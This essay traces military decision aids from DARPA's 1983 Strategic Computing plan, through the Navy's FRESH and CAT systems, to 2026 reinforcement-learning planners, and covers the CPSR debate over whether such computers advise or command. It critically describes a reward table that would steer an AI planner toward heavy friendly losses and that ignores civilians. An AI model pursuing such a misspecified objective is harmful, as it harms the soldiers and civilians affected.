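The second system has 100 times as many rules and 1/86,400 of the time. If the work grew only in proportion to the number of rules, the computer would have to work 8.6 million times faster. The comparison is rough, and its laboratory case is far smaller than the 2,000-rule systems that DARPA described, but it illustrates how a program that performs well in a laboratory demonstration may be far from ready for a ship. The task force added that writing the rules might cost more than everything else combined.

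Its recommendations were mostly about people and institutions:

- DARPA should develop as many of the applications as it could afford, provided that each had users in the services who were actively involved.
- The services should support trials in working units, such as the one aboard the carrier *Carl Vinson*, and look again at short postings, which moved officers on before a new system had settled in.
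- Researchers should start measuring performance on ordinary computers instead of waiting for perfected parallel ones.
- The Pentagon should pay for more university programmes in machine intelligence, since fewer than ten were of the first rank, and should keep the research as unclassified as possible.
- Developers should build expert systems that could read documents and revise their own knowledge without a human reader.

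The last of these would have made the rules easier to write but removed the person in the best position to notice a bad one. The demand for active users was more practical, because a naval officer who has to use a program is likely to complain early, when programmers can still change it.

The task force's members disagreed about how soon any of this would work, and published their conflicting views in signed appendices. Some worried that optimistic forecasts would distort the Pentagon's purchases for the next decade. The members did agree that the armed forces had barely begun to use the personal computers and networks already on sale and needed to attend to them at once, but they left that question to a further study. Ordinary computers might well have helped more officers by 1990 than a 20,000-rule expert system.

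### Generating courses of action in 2026

The Army is still trying to make computers generate courses of action, now with methods that do not require specialists to write thousands of rules. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes an unfinished prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute that covers three functions of the carrier system: generating options, simulating them and evaluating the results. It works on a much smaller scale, with about ten soldiers on each side in a mock village at Fort Irwin, California.

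The prototype uses reinforcement learning, in which a program repeatedly tries actions in a simulation and learns which earn the most points. The simulator takes the positions of both sides from planning software that soldiers already use. Corbett ran the prototype on a single desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000 and gave it up to six hours to produce a result. Six hours might suit a squad leader preparing for the next day, but it would be too long for a carrier commander under air attack.

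In place of tactical rules, the designer writes a scoring table. For an attack meant to destroy an enemy squad, the main entries are:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| The whole enemy squad is dead | +5 |
| The whole friendly squad is dead | −5 |
| Each enemy killed | +0.45 |
| Each friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |

Ignoring the small rewards for movement, if the program kills all ten enemies and loses nine of its own ten soldiers, it scores 9.5 − 4.5 = 5 points. If it kills five enemies and loses nobody, it scores only 2.25. Few squad leaders would choose the first result for a routine attack, but training would steer the program toward it. These are early values for a first experiment, and the designer can easily change them, but somebody has to notice the problem first. The table also has no entry for civilians or the rules of engagement, which DARPA had at least listed among its criteria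 in 1983.

In early tests of the simulation, the squad followed the route its leader had drawn. It could not do some things real squads do, such as sending a few soldiers ahead to scout, so a course of action that depends on good scouting would look worse in the simulation than in the field.

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes methods for most of the other functions. A language model would extract the unit's tasks from higher headquarters' orders. Another model, trained on the enemy's doctrine, would estimate the positions of unseen enemy units, and a third would rank the enemy's likely plans. The computer would then compare the options in a simulated battle and recommend one to the commander.

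This is very close to the cycle that DARPA described, and the commander has the same role in it. Explaining the recommendation has become harder. An expert system could list the rules it had applied, whereas Park and colleagues acknowledge that systems that learn directly from data are often difficult to interpret. They therefore want the computer to show the commander how it reached each predicted outcome and when in the operation a plan gains or loses its advantage.

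## What the Navy installed at Pearl Harbor and aboard the Carl Vinson

The Navy had been trying to give its commanders this kind of help well before DARPA's 1983 plan. In the mid-1970s, its electronics laboratory in San Diego was installing a test bed for command computers, called ACCAT, with DARPA's support. McCall's *A Digest of Research Applications for the Advanced Command Control Architectural Testbed* (1976) proposed 44 uses for it, matching the problems of fleet commanders and admirals at sea with research in artificial intelligence, databases, question-answering programs and decision aids. McCall favoured ideas that engineers could demonstrate quickly, so that the Navy could stop work on the ones that did not improve.

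The more modest research included question-answering programs. A simple one could answer "Where is the Foster?", and a better one would understand the follow-up "The Kennedy?" as the same question about a second ship. Other programs would alert the user when a figure in a database passed a preset limit. More ambitious research aimed at machines that officers could train to make choices for them. McCall expected a person to monitor these machines and normally to accept or change their proposals.

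Carnegie Mellon University's ZOG project, which involved the artificial intelligence pioneer Allen Newell, developed a computer system to help run the carrier *Carl Vinson* below decks. When a colleague asked Newell how much artificial intelligence the system contained, he answered "none". Roland and Shiman call the project technically successful but "unrealized in practice", while Sloane (1991) subtitled *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by the United States Navy* "Case Study of a Failure". Both can be right, since software can work without becoming part of a ship's routine.

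### Five programs for the Pacific Fleet

Strategic Computing paid for two separate naval projects. One continued Carnegie Mellon's work at sea. The other served the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, which managed ships across the whole ocean and usually had more time to decide than a carrier commander under attack. DARPA and the Navy planned five expert systems for it:

| Program | Purpose |
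|---|---|
| FRESH | Monitor the fleet's readiness and help assign ships |
| CASES | Compare the strength of American and hostile forces |
| CAMPSIM | Simulate the results of different courses of action |
| OPGEN | Develop operational plans |
| STRATUS | Help to develop and evaluate strategy for the whole theatre |

The computers arrived in 1985. The test bed was ready by March 1986, in a room near the operational headquarters. It received the same data as the headquarters but was isolated so that a mistake could not affect real operations. The first version of FRESH, the Force Requirements Expert System, followed in June, and the developers demonstrated it to DARPA and the Navy two months later. The demonstration included IRUS, a program that answered questions in the operations staff's own terms. IRUS recognised 5,000 words, a third of DARPA's target for written language.

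The Navy ran the test bed and set the requirements, so DARPA did not have to guess what officers wanted. Experienced officers and technicians tried each version and told the developers what to change. This was close to the Defense Science Board's advice about active users.

Texas Instruments and BTG built FRESH. A specialist from Texas Instruments interviewed officers on the fleet staff and turned their methods into a form the program could use. New software arrived every 45 to 90 days. The fleet's goals for FRESH included faster and more consistent decisions, with a smaller "role of emotion".

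### What FRESH knew about a ship

The most detailed description of FRESH comes from a Navy supply officer who studied whether the Atlantic Fleet could use it too. Sherwood (1988), in *System Input/Output Changes Required to Export the Force Requirements Expert System (FRESH)*, set out where its information came from:

| Information | How it reached FRESH | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of American and unfriendly forces | Computer links | As reports arrived |
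| Readiness ratings and some ship positions | The Pentagon's worldwide command system | Every six hours |
| Weapons aboard and quarterly schedules | Magnetic tape | Twice a week |
| Equipment installed on each ship | Magnetic tape | Every three to five months |
| Breakdowns and ship movements | A person at a keyboard | As reports arrived |

FRESH also stored fuel prices and the Navy's limits on time at sea. A ship could be deployed for no more than six months and then had to spend twice as long operating from its home port. The Navy had introduced the policy because long deployments were hurting morale and driving sailors out of the service.

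Some of the information in FRESH was badly out of date or wrong. Ships reported their weapons and their readiness in the same messages, but the designers of the computer link had left out the weapons data. Somebody had to copy it onto tape, so the weapons data in FRESH could be several days old.

The equipment records were worse. They listed every ship in a class as having the same equipment as the first one built. The Navy's parts centre estimated that, five years after construction of a class began, later ships shared at most half of the first ship's equipment. The database also contained duplicate entries and empty fields. When FRESH gave a wrong answer, the developers often could not tell whether the error was in the program or the data, which almost doubled the time needed to correct it.

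FRESH's main daily job was to list ships that were only marginally ready for combat or not ready at all. It compared each ship's reported rating with a threshold the staff had set, and issued an alert if the ship fell short. The alert did not give the cause, so a major breakdown and a gap in training could look the same on the list. An officer had to query FRESH further to find out which it was.

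### Finding a replacement for the Brewton

FRESH was more useful when a ship dropped out of a mission. In one test scenario from the Navy's San Diego laboratory, the frigate *Brewton* was sailing with a carrier to recover a spacecraft from the central Pacific. The mission needed a helicopter, a surface-search radar and an air-search radar. At 11:00 Greenwich time on 29 November, *Brewton* reported damage to its helicopter's main rotor. The spacecraft was due to land in the sea 124 hours later, at 15:00 on 4 December.

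An operator types the report into FRESH, which compares the new rating with the threshold and issues an alert. The officer asks how long the repair will take. If it will take too long, the officer sets the criteria for a replacement, and FRESH searches for ships that meet them. Sherwood lists the staff's questions for this scenario but not the program's answers, so the ships and figures below are invented. The fuel costs assume three barrels a mile at $25 a barrel.

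| Ship | Distance in nautical miles | Average speed needed | Difficulty | Fuel cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 6 knots | Its helicopter is also broken | Not calculated |
| B | 900 | 7 knots | It would exceed six months away | Not calculated |
| C | 1,200 | 10 knots | It would miss an anti-submarine exercise | $90,000 |
| D | 1,500 | 12 knots | None | $112,500 |

Ship A cannot do the job, and ship B would break the deployment rule. If C has a slightly better readiness rating than D, FRESH ranks C first and can show why. The officer asks what would happen if C went and learns that it would miss an exercise. Sending D would avoid that but cost $22,500 more. FRESH provides both facts, but the officer has to judge whether the exercise is worth the money.

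FRESH therefore stayed at the "recommend" step of the six-step scale. Sherwood thought FRESH had to explain its reasoning because no senior naval officer would accept a computer's recommendation without seeing how the computer had reached it.

If the faulty equipment records showed a radar that D did not have, the staff would probably discover the mistake when they contacted the ship. If the records omitted a radar that a fifth ship did have, that ship would never appear on the list, and nobody would have a reason to ask about it.

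### Fifteen hours or ninety minutes

The Good Science Project and Roland and Shiman's history both report that the Pearl Harbor system cut some planning tasks from 15 hours to 90 minutes, which Roland and Shiman date to 1987. Their notes cite DARPA's third and fourth annual reports on Strategic Computing and an internal plan from 1987. The claim therefore comes from the agency that was paying for the work and had to defend its budget. Neither history identifies the tasks or who timed them, so it is unclear whether the 15 hours were elapsed time or the combined labour of several people.

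On a visit to Pearl Harbor, Sherwood watched the staff use FRESH for the daily work of updating breakdowns and deciding what to do about them. This took minutes instead of the several hours it had taken by hand. The Atlantic Fleet still did this work manually, and replacing one ship could take several people a full working day or longer. They looked up which ships were nearby, relied on memory or reference books for each one's equipment, and then checked the schedules.

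Two people working an eight-hour day put in 16 hours of labour, so DARPA's 15 hours may describe a similar job. But Sherwood saw the job done in minutes, well under DARPA's 90, so DARPA may have timed a larger task. Sherwood did not set out to measure FRESH's effectiveness and was plainly enthusiastic about it. He compared offering it to the Atlantic staff with offering a tractor to a farmer who ploughed with a horse. FRESH probably saved a lot of time, but the tenfold figure is not well supported.

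Because FRESH was fast, the staff could also ask questions they would otherwise have skipped, such as what would happen to a battle group if it lost its Aegis cruiser, a ship built around a computerised air-defence system. FRESH worked out such cases without changing the real data. The Atlantic staff rarely worked out such cases because it took them so long, and they tended to wait until a ship had actually failed.

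FRESH had not become a central part of running the fleet, however. In March 1988 Sherwood still described its operational use as "very limited".

Sherwood also checked whether the program had concentrated power at headquarters, as some Army officers feared battle management would. The Pacific Fleet did control its ships more centrally than the Atlantic Fleet, and he at first suspected that FRESH was the cause. The Pacific staff told him that central control was their tradition.

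### The shipboard prototype

Carnegie Mellon's new system for the *Carl Vinson*, the Combat Action Team (CAT), was supposed to watch for threats to the carrier group and recommend responses, according to Roland and Shiman. One part displayed information on interactive maps and charts, and an expert system called FLASH was designed to recognise and announce possible threats. A third part, SKAT, would interview experienced officers and turn their answers into new rules. This was safer than letting the computer revise its own rules, which DARPA had proposed in 1983.

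The Navy installed CAT for testing in early 1986. It concluded from fleet exercises in May that the program was useful, and installed an improved version aboard the Carl Vinson in August, before the carrier left for six months in the western Pacific. Exercises are a good test of whether officers can use a program and want to keep it, but a weaker test of its threat warnings, because the opposing side is following an exercise plan and not trying to sink the ship.

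CAT could not run in real time, meaning as fast as events produced information. After a five-minute delay, an aircraft flying at 480 knots would be 40 nautical miles from its position on the screen. Such a delay hardly matters when the staff are choosing a ship to send next week, but in an air attack it could use up much of the commander's time to respond.

Secrecy made the program harder to improve. Much of the information that CAT needed was classified, and the Carnegie Mellon researchers neither had security clearances nor wanted them. They guessed what the real data looked like and tested their software with made-up data. Twice a year they sent a new version to the Navy's laboratory in San Diego, where staff with clearances adjusted it and added to its knowledge base. The laboratory removed everything secret before sending it back, so the researchers could not see what the Navy had added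 or how the program used it.

If the researchers assumed that every radar contact came with an altitude, but a fifth of the real reports left it out, the program would work in Pittsburgh and fail at sea. The Navy could report the failure but might not be able to show the researchers the messages that caused it. The laboratory sent its own people to Pittsburgh for long stays, which must have helped. Even so, a fault noticed just after one exchange might remain for six months until the next version, whereas FRESH was updated at least every three months.

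### What DARPA promised and what the Navy received

By early 1988 the Navy had working versions of only some of the functions in DARPA's plan:

| Function in the 1983 plan | What the Navy had |
|---|---|
| Picture of the battle area | Maps of ships' positions and tracks in FRESH, and a graphic display in CAT |
| Enemy intent | Threat warnings in CAT, but not in real time. FRESH recorded where unfriendly forces were |
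| Courses of action | Ranked lists of replacement ships in FRESH |
| Simulation | "What if" questions about ships and schedules. Work on CAMPSIM was not due to begin until 1988 |
| Evaluation | Readiness, missed duties and fuel costs in FRESH. Work on CASES had begun in August 1987 |
| Operation plan | None from OPGEN, on which work was also not due to begin until 1988 |
| Distribution of orders | None from FRESH |
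| Monitoring | Daily readiness alerts from FRESH |
| Learning | New versions from programmers, and SKAT's interviews with officers |

CASES started nearly a year late, probably because of budget problems. DARPA had also added four more military applications to Strategic Computing by 1987, which left less money for each. FRESH was the only one of the five Pearl Harbor programs in use, and it mostly helped the Navy manage its own ships, although DARPA had promised help with fighting an enemy.

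The Atlantic Fleet's staff wanted a version of FRESH that would not only recommend schedules but also automatically send each approved one down the chain of command as an order. They also wanted it to include ships from other NATO countries, with the option to exclude any country that stayed out of a crisis. Sherwood estimated that the changes would take at least nine months and 27 months of labour. He recommended going ahead but warned that Congress might not provide the money. It is unclear whether the transfer took place, or how long FRESH and CAT remained in use after 1990.

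### Why replacing a ship was easier than reading an enemy

FRESH's task was easier mainly because it relied on the Navy's reports about its own forces. A captain whose radar had failed had every reason to tell headquarters, and did so in a standard format, whereas an enemy captain would try to hide the failure. FRESH's data were poor, but the errors came from careless records, and people could correct them once they knew about them.

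The Navy had already experimented with the harder problem of combining messages and radar reports from different sources. Ferranti studied a program for doing this in *Evaluation of the Artificial Intelligence Program STAMMER2 in the Tactical Situation Assessment*. If a patrol aircraft reports a destroyer and, twenty minutes later, a radar detects a ship 15 miles away, these are probably two ships, because a destroyer steaming at 30 knots covers only ten miles in that time. But if the aircraft's position was wrong by five miles, they could be the same ship. The program has to determine which is the case before it can assess what the destroyer's captain intends.

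Rules for replacements were also easier to write. The six-month limit was Navy policy, and the staff could explain what each mission required, but they had no equivalent list of Soviet intentions. Even the officers who knew most about Soviet behaviour would have disagreed about some cases, and a programmer would have had to choose between their views or find a way to represent both.

Checking the answers was also difficult. If FRESH recommended a ship with a broken helicopter, somebody would find out within days, and the developers could correct the mistake. But if six aircraft approached a carrier and turned back, the staff might never learn whether they had been on reconnaissance or had abandoned an attack, so the developers could not tell whether the program had judged them correctly.

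The Los Angeles Times (1985) described how General Electric researchers spent two years putting one retiring specialist's knowledge of locomotives into a computer. They were adapting the program for the Defense Department and had visited Pearl Harbor to prepare a test system. The locomotive program succeeded partly because a mechanic can open a locomotive and see whether the computer named the right part, while an admiral has no comparable way to inspect an enemy's plans.

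FRESH was also supposed to produce five-year schedules from which the staff would build their quarterly ones. Instead, the staff spent weeks or months preparing quarterly schedules by hand, and FRESH extended them into the future. It based each battle group's schedule on the carrier's maintenance and assumed that the same escorts would always sail with the carrier. Because destroyers needed maintenance at different times, Sherwood thought their schedules might be sound for the first year but deserved little trust after that.

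## The dispute over whether computers should advise or command

While the Navy was preparing FRESH, computer scientists were arguing over whether the military should rely on such programs at all. The best-known critics belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR).

### CPSR and its assessment of Strategic Computing

CPSR grew out of a mailing list on nuclear war that researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, California, started in 1981. Finn and DuPont (2020) trace CPSR's first decade in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*. The members chose the name in the summer of 1982, copied their system of local chapters from Physicians for Social Responsibility, and registered as a non-profit early in 1983. Severo Ornstein, one of the founders, had worked on SAGE at the start of his career.

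CPSR's members debated whether to argue that the new weapons were morally wrong or to use their expertise to explain why the weapons would not work. Lucy Suchman, a researcher at Xerox, often led these discussions. In public, CPSR mostly made technical arguments. These were more persuasive coming from programmers, but they might no longer hold if the software improved.

Ornstein, Suchman and CPSR's first president, Brian Smith, published their assessment of Strategic Computing in February 1985, and Computers and People (1985) reprinted it that spring. They objected to relying on automated decisions in critical situations where reliable decisions might be impossible, "with computers or with humans". They did not object to the underlying research or to military projects as such.

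Ornstein and colleagues saw three trends making each other worse: weapons were becoming more powerful, the people planning an attack were further removed from its execution, and everything happened faster. A miscalculation could therefore become a disaster before anyone corrected it. By their account, DARPA had reasoned that fast battles forced commanders to rely on computers. Existing computers coped badly with surprises, so commanders had to fall back on people, who could not keep up either. DARPA proposed to build a much better computer, but the critics thought the agency had given no reason to believe that any computer could handle surprises.

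The assessment is less fair to the carrier system. It said DARPA promoted the view that machines could "largely, if not totally" replace people in critical decisions, yet the passage it quoted about the carrier system described a system that would only give advice. The claim fits missile defence, where DARPA expected almost complete automation, but the commander at sea would still make the choice. To extend their objection to the carrier system, the critics needed to show that advice can become command when time is short.

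### The case for giving commanders a computer

The argument for battle management computers had four steps:

1. Battles produce information and choices faster than a human staff can handle them.
2. People make more mistakes when they are tired, frightened or rushed.
3. The computer takes over staff work and only recommends.
4. The commander still decides, so he gets better advice without losing authority.

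The claim about speed was well supported for routine work, since FRESH cut the time for some jobs from hours to minutes. The armed forces also could not do without computers. Borning (1987) pointed out that the nuclear forces already used them to guide missiles, analyse sensor data and control communications.

Ornstein and colleagues replied that military technology had helped to create the time pressure that DARPA now wanted to relieve with more technology. Suppose two fleets each need 20 minutes to plan an attack. If one buys a computer that cuts this to five, it gains a 15-minute lead. When the other does the same, the lead disappears, and both fleets have 15 fewer minutes to notice a mistake. This is a good argument for the two sides to agree on limits, but an admiral already under attack gains no time by refusing to use a computer.

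DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, went furthest in suggesting that computers could prevent human error. In April 1984 he and two other officials told senators that lasers in space might have to fire at Soviet missiles so soon after launch that a computer would make the decision. Senator Paul Tsongas suggested running R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, for president. When Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake, Cooper interrupted: "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him not to want Cooper running the programme.

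Cooper's remark was off the cuff and concerned missile defence, so it is weak evidence of what DARPA intended for ships. The Pentagon's budget request that spring was more conventional. Officials asked Congress to raise the programme's funding from $50 million to $95 million and promised "dramatic new computational capabilities", according to an *Electronic News* article that Newman (1984) circulated online in *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84*. Jacky (2023), who was one of the Defense Department's critics, calls its responses to them "blustering" in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*.

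The false nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1980 supported both sides. In one, an operator had mounted a training tape on the wrong drive, and the warning system reacted as if the simulated attack were real. In another, a failing chip put random numbers into a message giving the number of incoming missiles. A person caused the first alarm, but people also recognised both as false. Ornstein and colleagues credited human judgement and common sense, and added that so far there had always been enough time to use them.

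Copies of a program also all make the same mistake, whereas people tend to make different ones. If the captains of ten ships each misjudge a certain kind of aircraft one time in 20, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten misjudge the same aircraft is about one in ten trillion. If all ten rely on the same program, with the same error rate, the chance is one in 20. Captains who trained at the same schools share some errors, so the real difference would be smaller, but it would still matter to a fleet whose ships are supposed to check one another's reports.

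### Whether a program can cope with surprises

The case against also had four steps:

1. Programs fail in situations that their authors did not foresee.
2. War produces many such situations.
3. Nobody can test the program in a real war beforehand.
4. A commander who is short of time will accept what the program recommends.

Ornstein and colleagues illustrated the first step with directions to a friend's house. People giving directions don't mention fallen trees, accidents or flat tyres, because the friend will know how to deal with them. People use this background knowledge without noticing it, so a specialist cannot simply list it for a programmer. The critics concluded that expert systems had less common sense than a small child.

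DARPA agreed that ordinary programs were too rigid for war and regarded artificial intelligence as the remedy. The critics thought artificial intelligence was too rigid as well. Thompson, in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, went further and argued that no computer could ever make decisions in war reliably. His title refers to a false alarm in 1960, when the warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up the rising moon. Engineers could correct for the moon afterwards, but they could not list everything else they had not anticipated.

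People also fail in unfamiliar situations, so the fair comparison is between an officer with the program and the same officer without it. A program with large gaps could still be useful if it reliably warned the officer when it could not handle a situation.

It is hard to make a program recognize a case that its rules do not cover. Suppose a program classifies aircraft as friendly, hostile or neutral by their speed, height and radio signals. A damaged American bomber flies home low and fast with its radio dead, and the program labels it hostile. Adding an "unknown" category would not help here, because every measurement matches an ordinary attacker. An officer who remembers that a bomber is overdue might hesitate, but the program would do so only if somebody had given it a rule about overdue aircraft.

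Some artificial intelligence researchers were also sceptical. David Waltz of Brandeis University thought that expert systems worked only in narrow fields where few variables mattered, and predicted that within 30 years people would probably consider them a dead end. In a published panel discussion (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott of Yale described a "deep unease" among experienced colleagues. He feared that expectations were too high and that a failure of Strategic Computing might bring disaster to the research field.

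Both sides accepted that war was unpredictable, and DARPA had given this as one of its reasons for starting the programme. But much military work is fairly routine, so unpredictability is a weaker objection to a program such as FRESH than to one that interprets an enemy's behaviour.

### McCarthy's reply on testing

CPSR's most prominent opponent among computer scientists was John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. He mainly disputed the claim that nobody could make reliable software for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence programme that followed President Reagan's March 1983 speech. His writing on testing also applies to the carrier system, though he did not defend that system in particular.

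In a letter of 31 July, McCarthy (1985) accused the critics of "speaking beyond their competence" to help a political cause. An official study had estimated that missile defence would need 6 to 10 million instructions. McCarthy replied that AT&T's telephone switching program had 50 million lines of code and about three times as many interconnections, and had worked well from the start. He added that programmers could mathematically prove parts of a program correct and test the whole in simulated battles more demanding than a real attack.

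The telephone example shows that size alone does not make a program unworkable. But AT&T had decades of records showing how people used telephones, whereas nobody had records of a large missile attack. Even with daily use, the company did not find every fault, and in January 1990 a software error disrupted its long-distance network for about nine hours.

A better example is the system for destroying rockets that veer off course after launch from Cape Canaveral. Martin Moore, a programmer at the contractor RCA who had written most of the software for its central computer, described it in a message distributed by Neumann (1985) in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*. Engineers could not fully test the system without deliberately blowing up a rocket, yet a failure to fire could kill thousands of people and a false command could destroy a space shuttle. Moore considered the risk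 acceptably low. His case refutes the claim that software needs a full test before anyone can trust it. It is a weaker model for battle, because the system tracked one rocket on a planned course and faced no enemy trying to deceive it.

Testing was easier for the carrier system than for missile defence, since the Navy could try it in exercises. Augarten (1986), in *Can Computers Be Fail-Safe?*, a hostile column in *PC Magazine*, allowed that realistic tests might be possible for battlefield weapons, though not for SDI. Even so, exercises are a slow way to establish reliability. If a program gives dangerously wrong advice in a fraction *p* of attacks, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without an error is

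(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a program fails in a proportion *p* of trials, its chance of completing *n* trials without an error falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3 divided by *p*. The Navy would therefore need about 3,000 trials without an error to be reasonably confident that the failure rate was below one in 1,000, which would take 75 years at 40 mock attacks a year. Showing a rate below one in 100 would take seven and a half years, provided that nobody changed the program in the meantime, but the developers of FRESH changed theirs several times a year.

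A computer could simulate 3,000 attacks much faster, as McCarthy suggested. Simulation is a good way to test whether a program can handle 500 aircraft at once, but a much worse way to find surprises, because a tactic that nobody has imagined will be missing from both the program and the simulation.

In the online discussion that August, the two sides were closer than their public statements suggested. McCarthy wrote that he had no position on whether SDI was feasible, although he hoped it was. He said only that no accepted principle of computer science ruled it out, and admitted he did not know the literature on software engineering. Peter Karp, defending CPSR, conceded that theory did not rule out proving such software correct. He asked programmers how likely they thought it was, from their own experience, that the software would be reliable enough given the danger to American cities. David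 Parnas, a software engineer who had resigned from a Pentagon panel on SDI, said he was claiming only that nobody could know the program was right.

The remaining disagreement was about the burden of proof. McCarthy thought the government should explore a promising defence unless somebody could show it was impossible, while CPSR wanted evidence of reliability before anyone depended on it.

In a later letter, McCarthy (1987) also questioned the critics' motives, writing that the activists against SDI were mainly those who had opposed every other defence programme, and that the computer problems were "just another thing to argue about". He had a point about motives, since CPSR's founders wanted to reduce the danger of nuclear war and had discussed whether to present their objections as moral or technical. But their political aims don't show that their objections about software were wrong.

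In *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility*, McCarthy (1984) drafted a proposal for a different organisation under CPSR's name, which would promote useful applications such as databases that exposed forged medical degrees. In 1985 he criticised Neumann's forum for listing the risks of computers and ignoring the risks of doing without them. This is a fair challenge to the critics of battle management, because people could die if a captain lacked a program that would have warned of a real attack.

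### When advice becomes command

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that there is no clear line between giving advice and making a decision when events move quickly, a connection the CPSR assessment did not make. He doubted that a commander would "think twice" if a computer reported that a missile would arrive in two minutes and suggested pressing button 3.

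Supporters could reply that accepting the advice may be sensible. The following invented figures show when that would be true:

| | Ordinary attacks | Unusual situations |
|---|---|---|
| Program is right | 98 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Officer is right without it | 80 per cent | 60 per cent |

If one situation in ten is unusual, an officer who always follows the program is right about 91 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for one who ignores it. If half the situations are unusual, the officer does better alone, with 70 per cent right compared with 64 per cent when following the program. The two methods are equally accurate when 37.5 per cent of situations are unusual.

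Whether deference is a mistake therefore depends partly on how often war produces situations the programmers did not foresee, and partly on how much harm each error does. In the first case the program lowers the average error rate, but in unusual situations the officer who follows it is wrong seven times in ten instead of four. If those situations include a false sign of attack during a crisis, following the program could do more harm than good despite the better average.

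The officer would do best to follow the program in ordinary attacks and rely on his own judgement in unusual ones, but he may have only two minutes to work out which kind he is facing. The program's explanation could help him if he has time to read it. Another safeguard is to have the officer make a plan first and let the computer criticise it, as BATTLE could for the Marines' artillery. That takes longer than approving a finished plan, so it is least practical when time is short, which is also when the officer is most likely to defer to the computer.

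Borenstein, who attended a NATO workshop on computers in command as a sceptic, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that decision aids might pose new dangers if they became more generally useful, but that this was unlikely to happen soon. Automation bias is a greater danger with a program that is usually right. Nobody in the dispute offered measurements of how often officers rejected bad advice under pressure, and the question became urgent after the Navy shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

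In *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1991), the philosopher Manuel De Landa argued more broadly that computers introduced as advisers tend to acquire the power to make decisions and gradually replace people. His main example came from war games. At first, human players made the decisions and computers calculated the results of each attack. But in games about nuclear war, the players kept refusing to use nuclear weapons and tried every form of negotiation first. The designers then replaced them with two programs, SAM and IVAN, that would use them. De Landa thought that if planners drew lessons from these games, the programs would already be influencing real strategy.

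The example shows designers removing people because they would not do what the exercise required. But it is only indirect evidence about command, because SAM and IVAN controlled no weapons and the officers who read the results could reject them. The designers may also have preferred a program because it could replay the same war hundreds of times with one assumption changed.

FRESH is a more direct example of the drift that De Landa described. The users themselves, the Atlantic Fleet's staff, wanted a version that would also send out approved schedules, which was one step closer to automatic command. They still wanted a person to approve every schedule, so the example supports the claim that computers take on more tasks but not the claim that people disappear.

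### Objections to a reliable machine

Some objections would remain even if the program worked perfectly. One is that responsibility for an order would be hard to assign. Suppose a program gives a 90 per cent probability that a radio transmitter belongs to an enemy headquarters, a commander approves an attack, and the building turns out to be a hospital. The program was working as intended, because an estimate of 90 per cent is expected to be wrong in one case out of ten. All three people involved may have acted reasonably, and each could hold someone else responsible, since the commander relied on the program, the programmer on a specialist's rule, and the specialist on experience from an earlier war.

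In Neumann's forum, Art Smith raised the same problem about programs that help doctors diagnose patients. Doctors have little reason to use such a program if they take the blame for its wrong answers, and its authors and publisher have little reason to write or sell it if the blame falls on them.

The military holds the commander responsible. Navies have long punished captains whose ships ran aground while a junior officer was in charge. That rule gives captains a strong reason to train and supervise their officers. It works less well with a program that the captain can neither retrain nor inspect, because his only sure way to avoid blame is not to use the program.

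Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London, tried to bring a similar objection to court. In February 1984, with CPSR's advice and endorsement, he sued Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger over the ability to launch nuclear missiles on an electronic warning, before anyone had confirmed an attack. He argued that this ability unconstitutionally delegated Congress's power to declare war. By this argument, launching on even a correct warning would start a war that Congress had not declared. Supporters of a quick launch could reply that a country under attack is already at war, but at that moment the only report of the attack would come from the computers.

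In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, even if the computers could produce acceptable answers. He distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which requires judgement formed by living a human life. According to the book, McCarthy once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing".

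An enemy ship might stop firing without surrendering while some of its crew gather on deck. McCarthy would ask experienced officers what makes them hold fire in such a case and write down their answers as rules. They might mention the crew's behaviour, the ship's remaining weapons, and the danger of a trick. Weizenbaum could accept all these rules and still object, because he thought a program using them would only be matching a pattern, without knowing what it is to be afraid of dying, as an officer who spares the crew does.

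A crew trying to surrender might reasonably prefer a program that spares them to an officer who does not. This is a serious problem for Weizenbaum's position, especially as frightened or angry people have often killed sailors who were trying to give up. His best defence is that an officer can recognise a reason for mercy that nobody thought to write down. But that defence depends on whether programs can cope with surprises, which is a factual question, and relies less on the purely moral objection. In *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986), McCarthy declined to repeat his case against Weizenbaum's book, saying he had already reviewed it at "more than sufficient length".

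The last objection was that war would become more likely if fewer Americans died in it. Critics of Strategic Computing thought that voters would more readily accept intervention in poorer countries if robots replaced soldiers, and that the robots might commit atrocities that no human witnessed. The additional wars could kill as many American soldiers as the robots saved. Suppose a country fights one war every 20 years and loses 1,000 soldiers in each, an average of 50 a year. If robots reduce the losses to 300 per war but the country fights every five years, the average rises to 60. If each war also kills 10,000 people on the other side, their average rises from 500 a year to 2,000.

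The same reasoning could be used against body armour or better field hospitals, which few people would want to withhold from soldiers. A strong defence may also make war less likely by discouraging an enemy from attacking. The critics offered no figures to show which effect was larger. The bombing of Laos gives their argument some support, because aircraft and sensors let the United States fight for years in a country where it could not openly send an army. But the objection applies mainly to machines that replace soldiers, and a computer that helps an admiral's staff write plans leaves almost as many sailors at risk as before.

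### Which disagreements were factual and which were moral

Better evidence could have settled some of these arguments, while others would have survived any experiment:

| Question | Kind | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Can a program recognise that a situation is unfamiliar? | Factual | Trials designed by people who had no part in writing it |
| Do rushed officers reject bad advice? | Factual | Exercises in which the program sometimes gives wrong answers on purpose |
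| Do lower casualties lead to more wars? | Factual, but very hard to test | Comparisons of many conflicts, which differ in other ways too |
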